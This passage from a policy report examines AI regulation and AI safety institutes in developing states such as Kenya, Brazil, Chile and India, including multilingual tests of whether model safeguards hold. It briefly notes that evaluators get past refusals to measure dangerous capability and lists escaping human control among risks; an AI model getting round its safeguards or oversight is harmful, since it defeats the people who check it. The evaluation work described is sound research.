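| Kenya | None | Bill from 2026 | Senate committee advised dropping it, December 2026 |
| Nigeria | None | Digital economy bill with duties on AI | In committee, July 2026 |
| Peru | Prohibitions in a criminal statute | Law of 2023 | In force |
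| South Africa | None | None; draft policy only | Government withdrew the draft, April 2026 |
| Kazakhstan | Not in the sample | Law of 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| Vietnam | Not in the sample | Law of 2025 | In force since March 2026 |

Kenya has a national AI strategy, a code of practice and a bill. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the bill, which had its first reading on 2 April. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), it would sort AI systems into four levels of risk, from unacceptable to minimal. The trade publication CIO Africa describes this approach as aligned with the EU's. The high-risk level would cover systems used in health care, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Anyone who supplies or uses such a system would first have to assess its risks and its effects on human rights.

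The Kenyan bill adapts European law rather than simply copying it. It would require companies whose AI affects employment to estimate job losses and help retrain workers, and it would make it an offence to distribute harmful AI-generated content that uses someone's voice or likeness without consent.

Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill was awaiting its second reading, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on the legislation tracker Mzalendo, when the Senate's technology committee objected to it. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reported in October that the committee considered the penalties too harsh and the rules too heavy for a young industry. Kenyan AI companies are mostly startups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health care, lending and education, and they have little money for lawyers. By 4 December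 the committee had advised the full Senate not to proceed until Kenya has a national AI policy, according to Whitehead (2026), in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*. That policy would be non-binding, like the AI strategy Kenya already has, which runs to 2030.

Brazil's general AI bill dates from 2023. In June 2026 the president of the lower house, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote pending a deal with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). A month later Congress postponed the bill until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). As of 1 October the lower house was still discussing it, with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, the Senate's news service, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da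 IA é analisada*, 2026).

Narrower Brazilian bills have moved faster. In June a committee of the lower house approved a bill that would give consumers a right to human review of automated decisions (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA*, 2026). *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026) reported on 3 December that the lower house had passed a bill, separate from the AI bill, on competition between large online platforms. That bill now goes to the Senate.

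Two of Brazil's three binding documents came from bodies that could issue them without Congress. In 2025 the National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, issued a resolution on the use of AI by judges and court staff. It is the only single-sector document in the sample that covers all four subjects. The electoral court issued rules on AI-generated campaign material for the 2026 elections. Both bodies could act quickly because they already had authority over the people concerned, but neither resolution applies to the companies that build the models.

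Nigeria's bill would have a regulator accredit auditors of AI systems and require the minister to report on compliance every year. It contains no prohibitions and does not require incidents to be reported. Nigeria has no binding rule on general-purpose models, despite its good score on the Global Index on Responsible AI.

India has nine documents with 20 provisions, more than most rich states in the sample. Only one of the nine is binding, a set of rules from February 2026 under which online platforms can lose their legal protection for what users post. India's voluntary guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents without penalties, so that companies will report their mistakes. This is defensible, since a regulator with few inspectors learns more when companies have no reason to hide their mistakes.

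South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, so the country has nothing that Schwab and colleagues could count. The withdrawal supports Stanford HAI's decision to list the country as still drafting.

Peru has had a law promoting AI since 2023, but it falls outside the mapping because it concerns AI in general. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025, and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one that December. Both laws classify AI systems by risk, as the EU does, and it is too early to tell how officials will enforce them.

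A hazard model would count Kazakhstan and Vietnam as adopters, but not Kenya and Brazil. This difference may reflect how their parliaments work more than their interest in regulating AI. Vietnam's ruling party controls its legislature, and Kazakhstan's parliament rarely stops a government bill, while Kenyan senators stalled their AI bill after considering what it would cost local companies. Adoption statistics will therefore make a country look slow if its parliament questions a foreign template.

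### Who can enforce the rules

The 101 documents name 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Governments created 31 of them for AI, and the other 113 are older ministries, regulators and agencies. About 48 per cent of the 144 have enforcement powers, including only four of the 31 new bodies (13 per cent) and roughly 65 of the 113 older ones (about 58 per cent).

Two of the four bodies are in the United Arab Emirates, one is the EU's AI Office, and the last is Kenya's Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, which exists only in the bill. So none of the six developing states has a working AI body with binding powers.

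The Kenyan commissioner would have strong powers on paper, including the power to inspect premises and records, summon witnesses, demand information and impose fines. The office would audit AI systems, keep a public register of high-risk ones, supervise trials of new products, investigate complaints and run AI literacy programmes nationwide. The bill does not specify how many staff the office would have, and funding would come from parliament's annual budget and from grants. If the office opened with these duties and only a handful of inspectors, it would be a clear case of premature load bearing. However, the commissioner could delegate powers to existing regulators.

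The penalties would also affect companies unevenly. The most serious offences carry a fine of up to five million shillings, about $39,000, or two years in prison. Ngugi also mentions fines based on turnover, but the Parliament of Kenya digest lists only fixed sums. If the fines are fixed, the committee was right to worry about who would end up paying them. The maximum would be trivial for an American AI company but could close a startup in Nairobi, whose directors would also be much easier to prosecute.

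Older regulators have an advantage over a new AI office because companies already answer to them. A central bank can write to its licensed banks about AI without waiting for parliament, because each bank expects questions at the next inspection. Of the 55 provisions that Schwab and colleagues class as enforceable guidance, 15 come from four documents by financial authorities in Israel, South Korea, the UAE and the UK.

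The equivalent Indian document imposes no requirements, because an advisory committee wrote it and the central bank has not turned it into instructions. Many developing states have a central bank that could issue such guidance, but it would bind only the institutions the bank supervises. A rule designed around fraud or outages might also not cover a dangerous model that causes neither.

### Whether the missing powers are a sign of imitation

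Eleven jurisdictions in the sample have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The institutes of the UK, Canada, Germany, Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, France, Switzerland and India have no enforcement powers, and the UK's has no statutory mandate either. Lacking these powers is therefore not a sign of isomorphic mimicry in a poorer state's AI safety institute, because the originals lack them too, though the new institute may also lack the means to do the testing.

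Income does not predict binding law on general-purpose AI either. Three of the six developing states (Brazil, India and Peru) have such law, as do seven of the 13 richer jurisdictions outside the EU institutions, if we count the UAE for rules that apply in one of Dubai's free zones. Including France and Germany, where EU law applies, would raise the seven to nine, but with so small a sample, the gap between three of six and nine of 13 would still be weak evidence that income matters.

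Non-binding rules on AI in general are much more common among the southern countries in the Global Index on Responsible AI than among rich ones. But in Schwab and colleagues' mostly rich sample, 78 per cent of provisions on general-purpose AI are non-binding, the same share as among those southern countries. The two studies count different things, so the match is partly coincidence, but it suggests that rich states also settle for non-binding rules when the companies they would have to bind are abroad.

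Schwab and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis. States without a leading AI company must govern models built elsewhere, by companies they cannot license or tax. They therefore give the work to existing institutions, which regulate the banks, platforms and public offices they already supervise. This explanation is better than imitation because it covers Japan as well as Kenya.

Even so, the same form can have different effects in a rich state and a poor one. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and Japan's government also requires testing from suppliers that want its contracts. A company that ignores the Kenyan government's advice has much less to lose. Developers probably also have less reason to volunteer their models to a small state's institute than to the UK's. Poorer states may therefore need legal powers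 more than the states whose institutes they are copying, but they are less able to use those powers against a foreign company.

Bills are a better place to look for mimicry. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding duties in the sample, while jurisdictions with larger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues suggest that jurisdictions with smaller AI industries may propose more ambitious rules, but they do not test this. One plausible reason is that a strict bill has almost no consequences for its sponsors before it passes. Another is that these states have fewer AI companies to object, though some Kenyan senators evidently listened to startups' objections.

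### The Brussels effect

European law is the usual template for strict AI bills. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The rules can spread through companies, which may follow them everywhere because running two versions of a product is expensive, or through other states, which may write similar rules into their own law.

The EU's data protection regulation is the standard example of an EU law that companies came to apply outside the EU. Companies had to rebuild how they stored data and asked for consent, and once they had, keeping a weaker system for other countries made little sense. Schwab and colleagues summarise a dispute over whether AI rules spread the same way. Christoph argues that they mostly do not, because a company can sell one model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures that come with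 it. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide.

Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model and $2 million on documents that European rules require it to give customers. Supplying the documents in Peru would earn it nothing, so Peruvian customers get the model without them. Now suppose European rules also require the company to retrain the model, for $10 million, to refuse help with cyberattacks, and that maintaining a second, unrestricted version would cost $5 million a year. The company will probably sell the retrained model everywhere, and Peru will gain some protection without passing a law.

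Both sides can therefore be right about different rules. Christoph's argument fits most of the EU's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, because they concern documents and oversight around a system. The rules for general-purpose models are closer to Iradukunda's case, and Christoph accepts that mitigation requirements for the most advanced models could be an exception. But the detailed measures are in a code that binds only the companies that sign it, so this form of the Brussels effect depends on a few developers continuing to cooperate.

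Governments outside the EU have mostly copied the EU rules that companies are least likely to apply abroad on their own. Except for South Korea, the jurisdictions in the sample adopted the EU's high-risk category but not its category for general-purpose models. Each state that adopts the high-risk rules needs its own officials to check documents in hospitals, schools and banks. A state might get some benefit from the model rules without doing anything, and Switzerland seems to be counting on this. An expert who reviewed the Swiss findings attributed the country's lack of AI rules to its reliance on the reach of the EU's act.

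A poor state cannot always choose freely between these routes. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, describe EU rules as one of several outside pressures, alongside American companies, cloud services and chip controls, and Chinese cooperation programmes. They argue that many developing states choose among these models while short of money and dependent on foreign technology, and that small island states rely heavily on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations. This makes it harder to call such copying emulation, because a government with nobody to write its own text may copy one it does not much admire.

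### Chile's bill and Chile's chatbots

Chile is the clearest example in the sample of a government writing European AI rules into a bill. It sent the bill to Congress in May 2024, and one of the Chilean experts Schwab and colleagues consulted described the revised text as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act. The bill had four mandatory provisions on testing, for both suppliers and users of AI systems. Nothing in the mapping suggests that the EU demanded the bill in return for anything, so Chile's borrowing looks like emulation or learning rather than coercion.

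In Chile, academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed the European text at the public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 did not support it. At the end of August, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported that the new government would replace the whole text. The science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the old version "incongruente" (incongruous). The new one was to draw on the examples of the United States and Singapore and put more emphasis on investment. Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reported that experts warned the hard part would be cutting bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected.

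CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reported that by early November the bill was moving through the Senate, and that its stated aim was to regulate each technology in proportion to its context and actual impact. That aim is still fairly close to the EU's idea of stricter duties for riskier uses. But later that month, the El Mostrador opinion column *Chile y OpenAI ante el desafío de regular la inteligencia artificial* (2026) pointed out that Chile still had no common rules for evaluating and auditing high-risk systems.

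Chilean officials turned to the European text first, which is evidence for the Brussels effect. But the text lost its support before it became law, and this is the stronger point if we care about what companies have to do. The EU also amended its AI Act in 2026, and the researcher Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite as a sceptic, describes the Act's implementation as repeatedly delayed. A government that copies a law still under revision may end up with duties that the EU itself has relaxed.

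Chile passed a data protection law that closely follows the European model, but it may be delayed. In October 2026 a Senate committee unanimously approved the general idea of postponing its start until December 2027, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). The delay would give companies and public bodies more time to adapt and the new data protection agency more time to write its rules. This is a sensible way to avoid overloading the agency, but Chileans would wait another year for the rights in the law.

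Chile's lower house also approved a narrower AI bill in August 2026, according to Inversor Latam's *La Cámara de Diputados de Chile aprobó un proyecto de ley* (2026). The bill would create a right to "digital integrity" that covers a person's image, body and voice, and heirs could defend that right after the person's death.

A recommendation on transparency about AI from Chile's national consumer agency, rather than a law, is the measure that seems to have changed companies' behaviour. Companies resisted it at first. Chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed by Schwab and colleagues.

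The recommendation had advantages over the bill. Complying was cheap, and anyone who opened a chat window could see whether a company had done so. It also came from an agency that already dealt with those companies, much like a central bank's letter to its banks. The same expert thought such agencies can keep up with technology better than a legislature, but accepted that they make rules without a democratic vote. Such a recommendation can get a shop to label its chatbot, but it would hardly persuade a foreign developer to hand over an unreleased model for testing.

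The evidence is one anonymous interviewee's account, with no count of websites before and after. The EU's AI Act could also be part of the reason. It requires that users be told they are talking to a chatbot, so a software company that added the notice for European customers may have left it on in Chile. Checking the same suppliers' chatbots on Peruvian shopping sites would help test this. If the notice appears there too, the Chilean agency probably deserves less credit.

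## What AI safety institutes in developing states can do

Governments set up AI safety institutes to test AI models for problems that take a lot of work to find, such as whether a model would help someone break into a bank or misunderstand a woman describing the start of labour in her own language. By contrast, anyone can check whether a Chilean shop's chatbot identifies itself as AI by opening a chat window. Kenya, India and Brazil have moved towards having an institute. So has China, which is also on the OECD's list of developing states but has leading AI companies.

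### What testing a model takes

A hypothetical institute has four staff, the same number as the hypothetical CERT, and no contacts at any AI company. To test a model, it needs access to the model, tasks to give it, people to run the tests and read the answers, computing power, and somebody who will act on the result.

Anyone can get basic access to a model by opening an account and sending questions through a public interface, the paid connection that businesses use. The institute then sees the product as its citizens do, with the developer's filters in place. The developer may replace the model a month later, so a result can go out of date before the institute publishes it. Staff can avoid this problem by keeping a fixed copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and they can also try removing its safeguards. For a closed model, only the developer can supply a version before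 release or one that does not refuse dangerous requests. The established institutes get that access through voluntary arrangements with the companies, as Orembo (2026) points out in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*.

Researchers have published many sets of tasks for testing AI models, but mostly in English. To test models in other languages, an institute needs translators who know the subject. It also needs specialists for tasks about weapons, and it has to keep those tasks secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

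Software for running tests is free, because the UK's institute gives away its own, called Inspect. Reading the answers is the slow part. Suppose the staff want to know whether a model's safeguards hold in Kiswahili as well as in English. They write 400 requests that the model ought to refuse, translate them and send both sets. The model refuses 95 per cent of the English requests and 85 per cent of the Kiswahili ones. The standard error of that 10-point gap, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, is

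√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 0.021

so the true gap probably lies between 6 and 14 points. Sending the questions would cost a few dollars. Reading all 800 answers at three minutes each takes 40 hours, or one bilingual person's working week. The staff could ask a second model to mark the answers, but they would still have to check a sample of its marking by hand.

Four people could therefore produce a useful result in about a month, but it would not show how dangerous the model would be in expert hands. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still be able to, and evaluators usually have to get past the refusals to find out. Agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, are also harder to test. For example, an evaluator has to build a simulated company to test whether an agent can break into one.

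| Step | Through a public interface | With a downloaded open-weight model | Only with the developer's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Released models, with filters | Full control of a fixed copy | Unreleased closed models, or versions that do not refuse |
| Tasks | Any the staff can write | Any the staff can write | None, though developers can share their own |
| People | Translators and readers | Also engineers to run the model | Also specialists whom the developer trusts with secrets |
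| Computing power | The developer's, at a price per question | The institute's own or rented | Usually the developer's |
| Acting on the result | Publish it, or advise ministries that buy AI | The same | Fixing the model before release |

The institute will probably have no enforcement power, like most of the institutes it would be copying, but it can warn the public or advise a hospital not to buy an AI system.

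### Kenya, India and Brazil

Kenya belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes but has no institute of its own. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) lists a project to "develop a national AI risk and safety institute" in one line of a long table, without naming a host, budget or opening date. The government measures success in that part of the strategy by the number of ethical and safety policies and regulations it adopts, so it could meet this measure without testing any model. *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan*, from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says only that Kenya would "potentially" develop the institute.

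Funding for the strategy is also uncertain. CIPIT reports that the government has allocated 152 billion shillings (about $1.19 billion) to it, half for infrastructure. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* describes the same sum as a cost that the government has not fully worked out how to finance. The newspaper's account is more believable. Digital Policy Alert's *National AI Strategy 2025-2030 Implementation Roadmap* lists the strategy's implementation plan, released on 31 December 2025, as "under deliberation". Kenyan officials acknowledged in the strategy that the country lacks the computing power to deploy large language models, that its AI work relies heavily on foreign funders, and that skilled people may leave for better pay.

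Kenya has been much more active in diplomacy. Its special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo, represented it when the network began work in San Francisco (Mabonga, *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*). In September 2026 Thigo said Kenya was working with countries including Australia and the UK on an AI safety declaration with a particular focus on children (Capital FM, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026). Eight days later, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the government had agreed a framework for cooperation with Anthropic, an American AI company. Such agreements could lead to access for testing but do not amount to it, and neither declaration sets up an institute. Kenya's closest equivalent to a testing body may be the Communications Authority's regulatory sandbox, a scheme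 for supervising new AI applications.

India's government announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025 as part of the "Safe and Trusted" pillar of the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, according to Sengupta (2026) in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*. Its mandate is to promote research suited to India's languages and society, using Indian data. When the cabinet approved the mission in 2024, it set aside about 20 crore rupees, or $2.5 million, for the whole pillar. That was about 0.2 per cent of the mission's budget, most of which went to computing power, start-ups and innovation.

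The government meant the institute to work through universities and other partners instead of a single laboratory. That is cheap and sensible, but it makes it hard to tell what the institute itself does. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a report and transcript of a session at the February 2026 Delhi AI summit, includes a speech by Abhishek Singh, one of the mission's leaders. Singh said India had no benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, for judging models in its languages, 22 of which are official. He then listed places with relevant expertise: a centre at the engineering university IIT Madras, Microsoft's research arm, the UK's institute and the OECD. He did not mention India's own institute, which was by then a year old. This omission proves little, because the list was unscripted and the Madras centre may well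 do work that India would credit to its institute. The lack of benchmarks is better evidence that the institute has made little progress, because an institute with this mandate would need them first.

In March 2025, CEBRI, a think tank in Rio de Janeiro, and the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio (ITS-Rio) proposed an AI safety institute for Brazil (CEBRI, 2025). It would be a technical and advisory body with independent governance and would not duplicate the work of existing regulators. The two organisations wanted to start a national debate, but CEBRI's chapter on existing institutes gives Brazil its own section, alongside the UK and Japan. A count based on such lists can easily include an institute that was only proposed. The report also examines Inmetro, Brazil's national metrology institute, which would be a natural host because it already works on measurement and product standards.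 The United States put its AI institute inside its standards agency, and Singapore gave the job to an existing university centre.

Schwab and colleagues searched for AI bodies in India, Kenya and Brazil until July 2026 and found only one that evaluates AI, which is in India.

| | Kenya | India | Brazil | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | Project in the 2025 strategy | Announced in January 2025 and in existence by July 2026 | Think tanks' proposal of March 2025 | Operating since November 2023 |
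| Host | None named | IndiaAI Mission, with universities | Independent body proposed | Science and technology ministry |
| Money | No separate budget in the strategy | About $2.5 million for the whole safety pillar | None attached to the proposal | £100 million to start with |
| Joint tests in 2025 | Took part in both | Took part in neither | Took part in neither | Helped lead both |

The British government initially committed £100 million, roughly fifty times what India set aside for its safety pillar. By 2025 the UK's institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested leading models before their release. It publishes the *Frontier AI Trends Report* on what the most advanced models can do. No developing state will match this soon, and India's mandate suggests that its government is not trying to.

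### What the joint tests show

The network's members have run joint tests, which are better evidence of capacity than a strategy because participants have to produce something. Singapore, the UK and the United States ran the first in late 2024, and Kenya joined the next two.

The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the aim as building common best practices for testing. The evaluators used two open-weight models, so they needed no company's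 permission, and tested them in ten languages. These included Kiswahili, one of Kenya's two official languages, and Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak. India took no part, so foreign institutes produced the evidence on Telugu.

The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The evaluators also found that human readers and a model acting as judge did not always agree. They concluded that translators should adapt requests to the local culture instead of translating them word for word. These findings are useful to a small institute because the scarce resource in such a test is people who understand both the language and the request, and Kenya has plenty of Kiswahili speakers.

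The third exercise, whose results were published in July 2025, tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The same nine members took part, and Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* credits them with pooling technical and linguistic expertise. But only three of the nine, including the EU's AI Office, ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Taking part in an exercise is therefore weak evidence of which tests a member can run. Most of the rich members did not run the cybersecurity tests either.

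Four people from Kenya seem to have contributed to the third exercise, about as many as from Japan, which helped to lead it. The Kenyan strategy also lists at least one of them as a collaborator, under the name of a private AI company. Kenya evidently has people who can do this work, though the government may have brought them in from outside.

Australia did much the same. It took part in both exercises of 2025 before it announced its own institute that November. For the third exercise, it drew on outside researchers from its national science agency, the Gradient Institute and security companies, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A government can therefore contribute to a test by finding the right people for a few months. But Australia had many organisations to ask, while Kenya has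 only a handful of specialists. If they moved abroad, Kenya would keep its seat in the network but lose most of what it contributes.

A solo test would be stronger evidence. If a Kenyan team chose a question, tested a released model and published its methods and results, other institutes could repeat the work to check the results. A solo test would cost very little, as the Kiswahili example shows.

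### The Delhi mapping

*Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, by the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, compares the governance, objectives and functions of AI safety institutes in 11 jurisdictions. It covers Kenya, Brazil, India, China and seven richer jurisdictions, including the US, the EU and Singapore. The centre launched the results in November 2025 (*Operationalising AI Safety*, 2025).

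The mapping included "upcoming" institutes as well as existing ones, and its researchers chose jurisdictions to represent every region, according to *AI Safety Institutes in the Global South*, a note by the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, the German foundation that supported the work. This is why Kenya and Brazil were included. Sengupta's later list of ten institutes, which borrowed from the mapping, left out both countries and added South Korea and Australia. The mapping is a good source on what governments intend, but not a reliable count of working bodies.

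One paper advises new institutes to include people from outside government in their governance, seek a larger part in international safety work, and choose carefully where to use their limited money and skills. It warns that the experience of existing institutes may not transfer to poorer states, which have less access to resources and face local risks such as bias and low digital literacy. It also raises the concern that richer governments are turning from safety to innovation. Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* describes the same turn at the Paris summit of February 2025. A state that models its institute on Britain's may be copying an institution whose purpose is changing.

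The advice is sound but general. A minister would be helped more by knowing which tests a staff of four should run in their first year, and that depends on what the institute is for.

### Which harms to test for

Evaluators in rich states look mainly for dangerous abilities in the most advanced models, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or escaping human control. Developing states have good reason to do this too. A model that writes working malware threatens a bank in Nairobi as much as one in London, and the bank in Nairobi probably has weaker defences. Kenya had appeared in Anthropic's threat report only days before the two signed their declaration, so misuse of advanced AI is a domestic problem too. A government that has nobody to run such tests also has to accept what companies and foreign institutes tell it.

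Orembo, who works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, accepts that these risks are real but thinks testing only for them misses most of the harm in Africa. She separates model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses the system on people. A credit-scoring system may shut out informal workers who have no payslips, and an automated welfare system may leave people with no way to appeal. A model could pass every test at the UK's institute and still cause these harms. Safety rules written in rich states also assume working courts, strong data protection authorities and a press that exposes failures.

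Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* makes the same argument about targeted hate, discrimination and elections. Encode Justice (2025), a youth-led advocacy group, had already proposed institutes in the Global South and tests of language and cultural bias.

The most alarming examples come from medicine. Orembo cites a UN scientific panel's finding that AI has mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. At the Delhi session, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that "waters have broken" is translated from some local languages as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss an emergency. Neither example shows how often such errors happen, and a country would need an institute, or something like one, to find out.

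Kenya could start by testing a chatbot that its government's strategy lists as a priority, which would give advice on pregnancy and childbirth in local languages. Midwives could write 200 messages in one language, 30 of them describing emergencies, and count how often the chatbot tells the woman to go to hospital. If it missed three of the 30 emergencies, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 2 to 27 per cent, so the midwives would need to write many more before anyone could call the chatbot safe. But even a rough result would be enough to delay the launch. As the customer, the health ministry could order the delay without a new law or a foreign company's help.

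Some deployed systems are harder to test for harms because they have no public interface. To test a bank's credit-scoring system, the institute would need the bank's cooperation or a regulator that can demand it. Getting that access is still easier than persuading an American developer to hand over an unreleased model, because a Kenyan regulator already has authority over Kenyan banks.

A team of four also adds more by working on local harms. Well-funded institutes already test for biological and cyber risks, and a fifth or sixth assessment from a team without the developer's help would add almost nothing. Few of those institutes are likely to test how a chatbot answers questions about childbirth in Luo or Kikuyu. This gap may be growing. The UK renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, which Sengupta interprets as a move towards security and away from wider effects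 on society.

Defining safety broadly also carries a risk. At the Delhi session, Thigo included environmental damage, bias, misinformation and the whole life of an AI system under safety. Each of these matters, but an institute with four staff and a mandate to cover them all would be taking on more than it could yet handle, a problem known as premature load bearing. It might write reports on every issue without testing any AI systems. Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant complained at the same session that nobody has clearly defined safety and that companies face no penalty for being unsafe.

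Some tests serve both sides. The second joint exercise checked whether safeguards against crime hold in Kiswahili, which matters to anyone worried about dangerous models, since a criminal can switch languages. It also required knowledge that a Kenyan institute would have and a British one would have to get from others. I think this test and the childbirth chatbot would be a better use of four people in a small institute's first year than trying to copy the UK's programme.

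### One institute for Africa or many

Orembo doubts that every African country could run an institute capable of evaluating advanced models, and proposes a single institute under the African Union. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said in Delhi that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own institutes soon.

African states have a good reason to share an institute because their languages cross borders. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub, told the same session that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that the hub works on 50. A set of test questions in Kiswahili would serve Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, so it would be wasteful for each government to pay for its own. A shared institute could also buy computing power once, and a developer that ignores a request from one small state might answer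 one made on behalf of a continent.

Pacific governments had good reason to keep a shared CERT's foreign analysts off their networks. A shared AI institute would mostly avoid this problem, because testing a released model reveals nobody's secrets. It would still depend on member states for annual funding.

Orembo's own argument counts against leaving everything to a regional body. If the harm comes from how a particular hospital or bank uses AI, somebody has to examine that hospital or bank, and a team at the African Union has no authority over either. A government would also have to be willing to act on the results. Splitting the work would deal with both problems. A regional centre could write the language tests, run them on new models and negotiate with developers, while one or two people in each country tested systems in local services and took the findings to a regulator. This resembles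 the network Adams and colleagues proposed for Pacific CERTs, and a country could begin its part without waiting for the African Union.

Some groups are already starting on the shared part without governments. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which brings together research organisations from Asia, Africa and Latin America, launched at the Delhi session with five projects for its first year:

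- test questions in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- methods of evaluation, beginning with effects on jobs
- tests of AI tools for health workers

ITS-Rio, which helped write the Brazilian proposal, is leading the work on methods with the network, so Brazilian researchers may produce evaluations before Brazil has an institute. At the same summit, AI companies voluntarily committed to share data on how people use their models and to support tests in more languages. If the companies follow through, all five projects could become cheaper.

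Several other bodies are competing for a role. Eswatini has opened a centre for AI standards that is meant to make African businesses less dependent on outside assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that a new African council will advise governments on AI rules, including on local languages. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre that Singh mentioned, noted in Delhi that several safety networks were launching at once and asked them to coordinate. The same few specialists would have to staff all of them, and founding meetings would leave them less time to read models' answers.

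## How far the cybersecurity record applies to AI

Most of the evidence on whether capacity follows adoption comes from cybersecurity, because no AI safety institute in a developing state is old enough to judge. This evidence is useful for AI only where CERTs and AI safety institutes work alike. Both employ a few specialists, mostly give advice, and depend on what companies choose to tell them. Some of their differences make a copied institution more likely to lack capacity in AI than in cybersecurity, and others make it less likely.

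### Who would notice an empty institute

A CERT serves victims of cyberattacks in its own country. If a bank reports an attack and nobody answers, the bank knows the CERT is failing and can complain to a minister. Many victims never report attacks, as Jamaica's CERT found, but the reports a CERT does receive regularly test its team.

An AI safety institute mostly studies foreign products, and few people at home are waiting for its results. If Kenya opened the institute planned in its strategy and the staff tested nothing for three years, no hospital would lose a service, and foreign developers would hardly object. Where a formal commitment led to real change, employees or activists outside the organisation had often pressed for it. Few people would press an AI safety institute in this way, so an inactive one could survive longer than an inactive CERT. It can reduce this risk by working for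 a domestic customer, such as a health ministry that needs test results to decide whether to launch a chatbot on childbirth and will notice if they do not arrive.

However, outsiders can check an institute's work more easily than a CERT's, which makes decoupling harder. If the institute publishes a test's questions, answers and scoring rule, a university can put the same questions to the same model and see whether it gets similar answers. Outsiders can't check a CERT's claim that its incident response is "intermediate" in this way.

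CERTs also have a good reason to publish little, since victims expect confidentiality. An AI institute has to keep test tasks about weapons secret, but it has little reason to withhold a test of whether a chatbot understands Kiswahili. Three years without a published test would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the institute has no real capacity.

### What each profession has agreed

The head of a new CERT can consult a list, published by FIRST (2019), of services that a team might offer. FIRST expects no team to offer them all. Kossakowski (2019) reports in *Computer Security Incident Response Team (CSIRT) Services Framework* that experts from FIRST's community wrote the list with support from ITU and from TF-CSIRT, a European association of response teams. Huynen, in *FIRST CSIRT Services Framework*, has put the list into a data file for MISP, free software that CERTs use to exchange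 information on attacks.

Teams with little real capacity can use such a list as easily as serious ones. The head of a four-person CERT can pick two or three services from it and learn them from a neighbouring team. A ministry can also copy the whole list into a decree, and nearly every team that Hountomey and colleagues surveyed claimed to offer nearly every service.

AI safety institutes have no comparable list and few agreed pass marks. A technician who removes malicious software can check whether the computer is clean, but an institute that finds a model refusing 85 per cent of dangerous requests in Kiswahili has to decide for itself whether that is good enough. Most of the testing rules that Schwab and colleagues collected do not define a pass. This means a weak institute can never clearly fail, and a good one will find it harder to tell a ministry not to buy a product.

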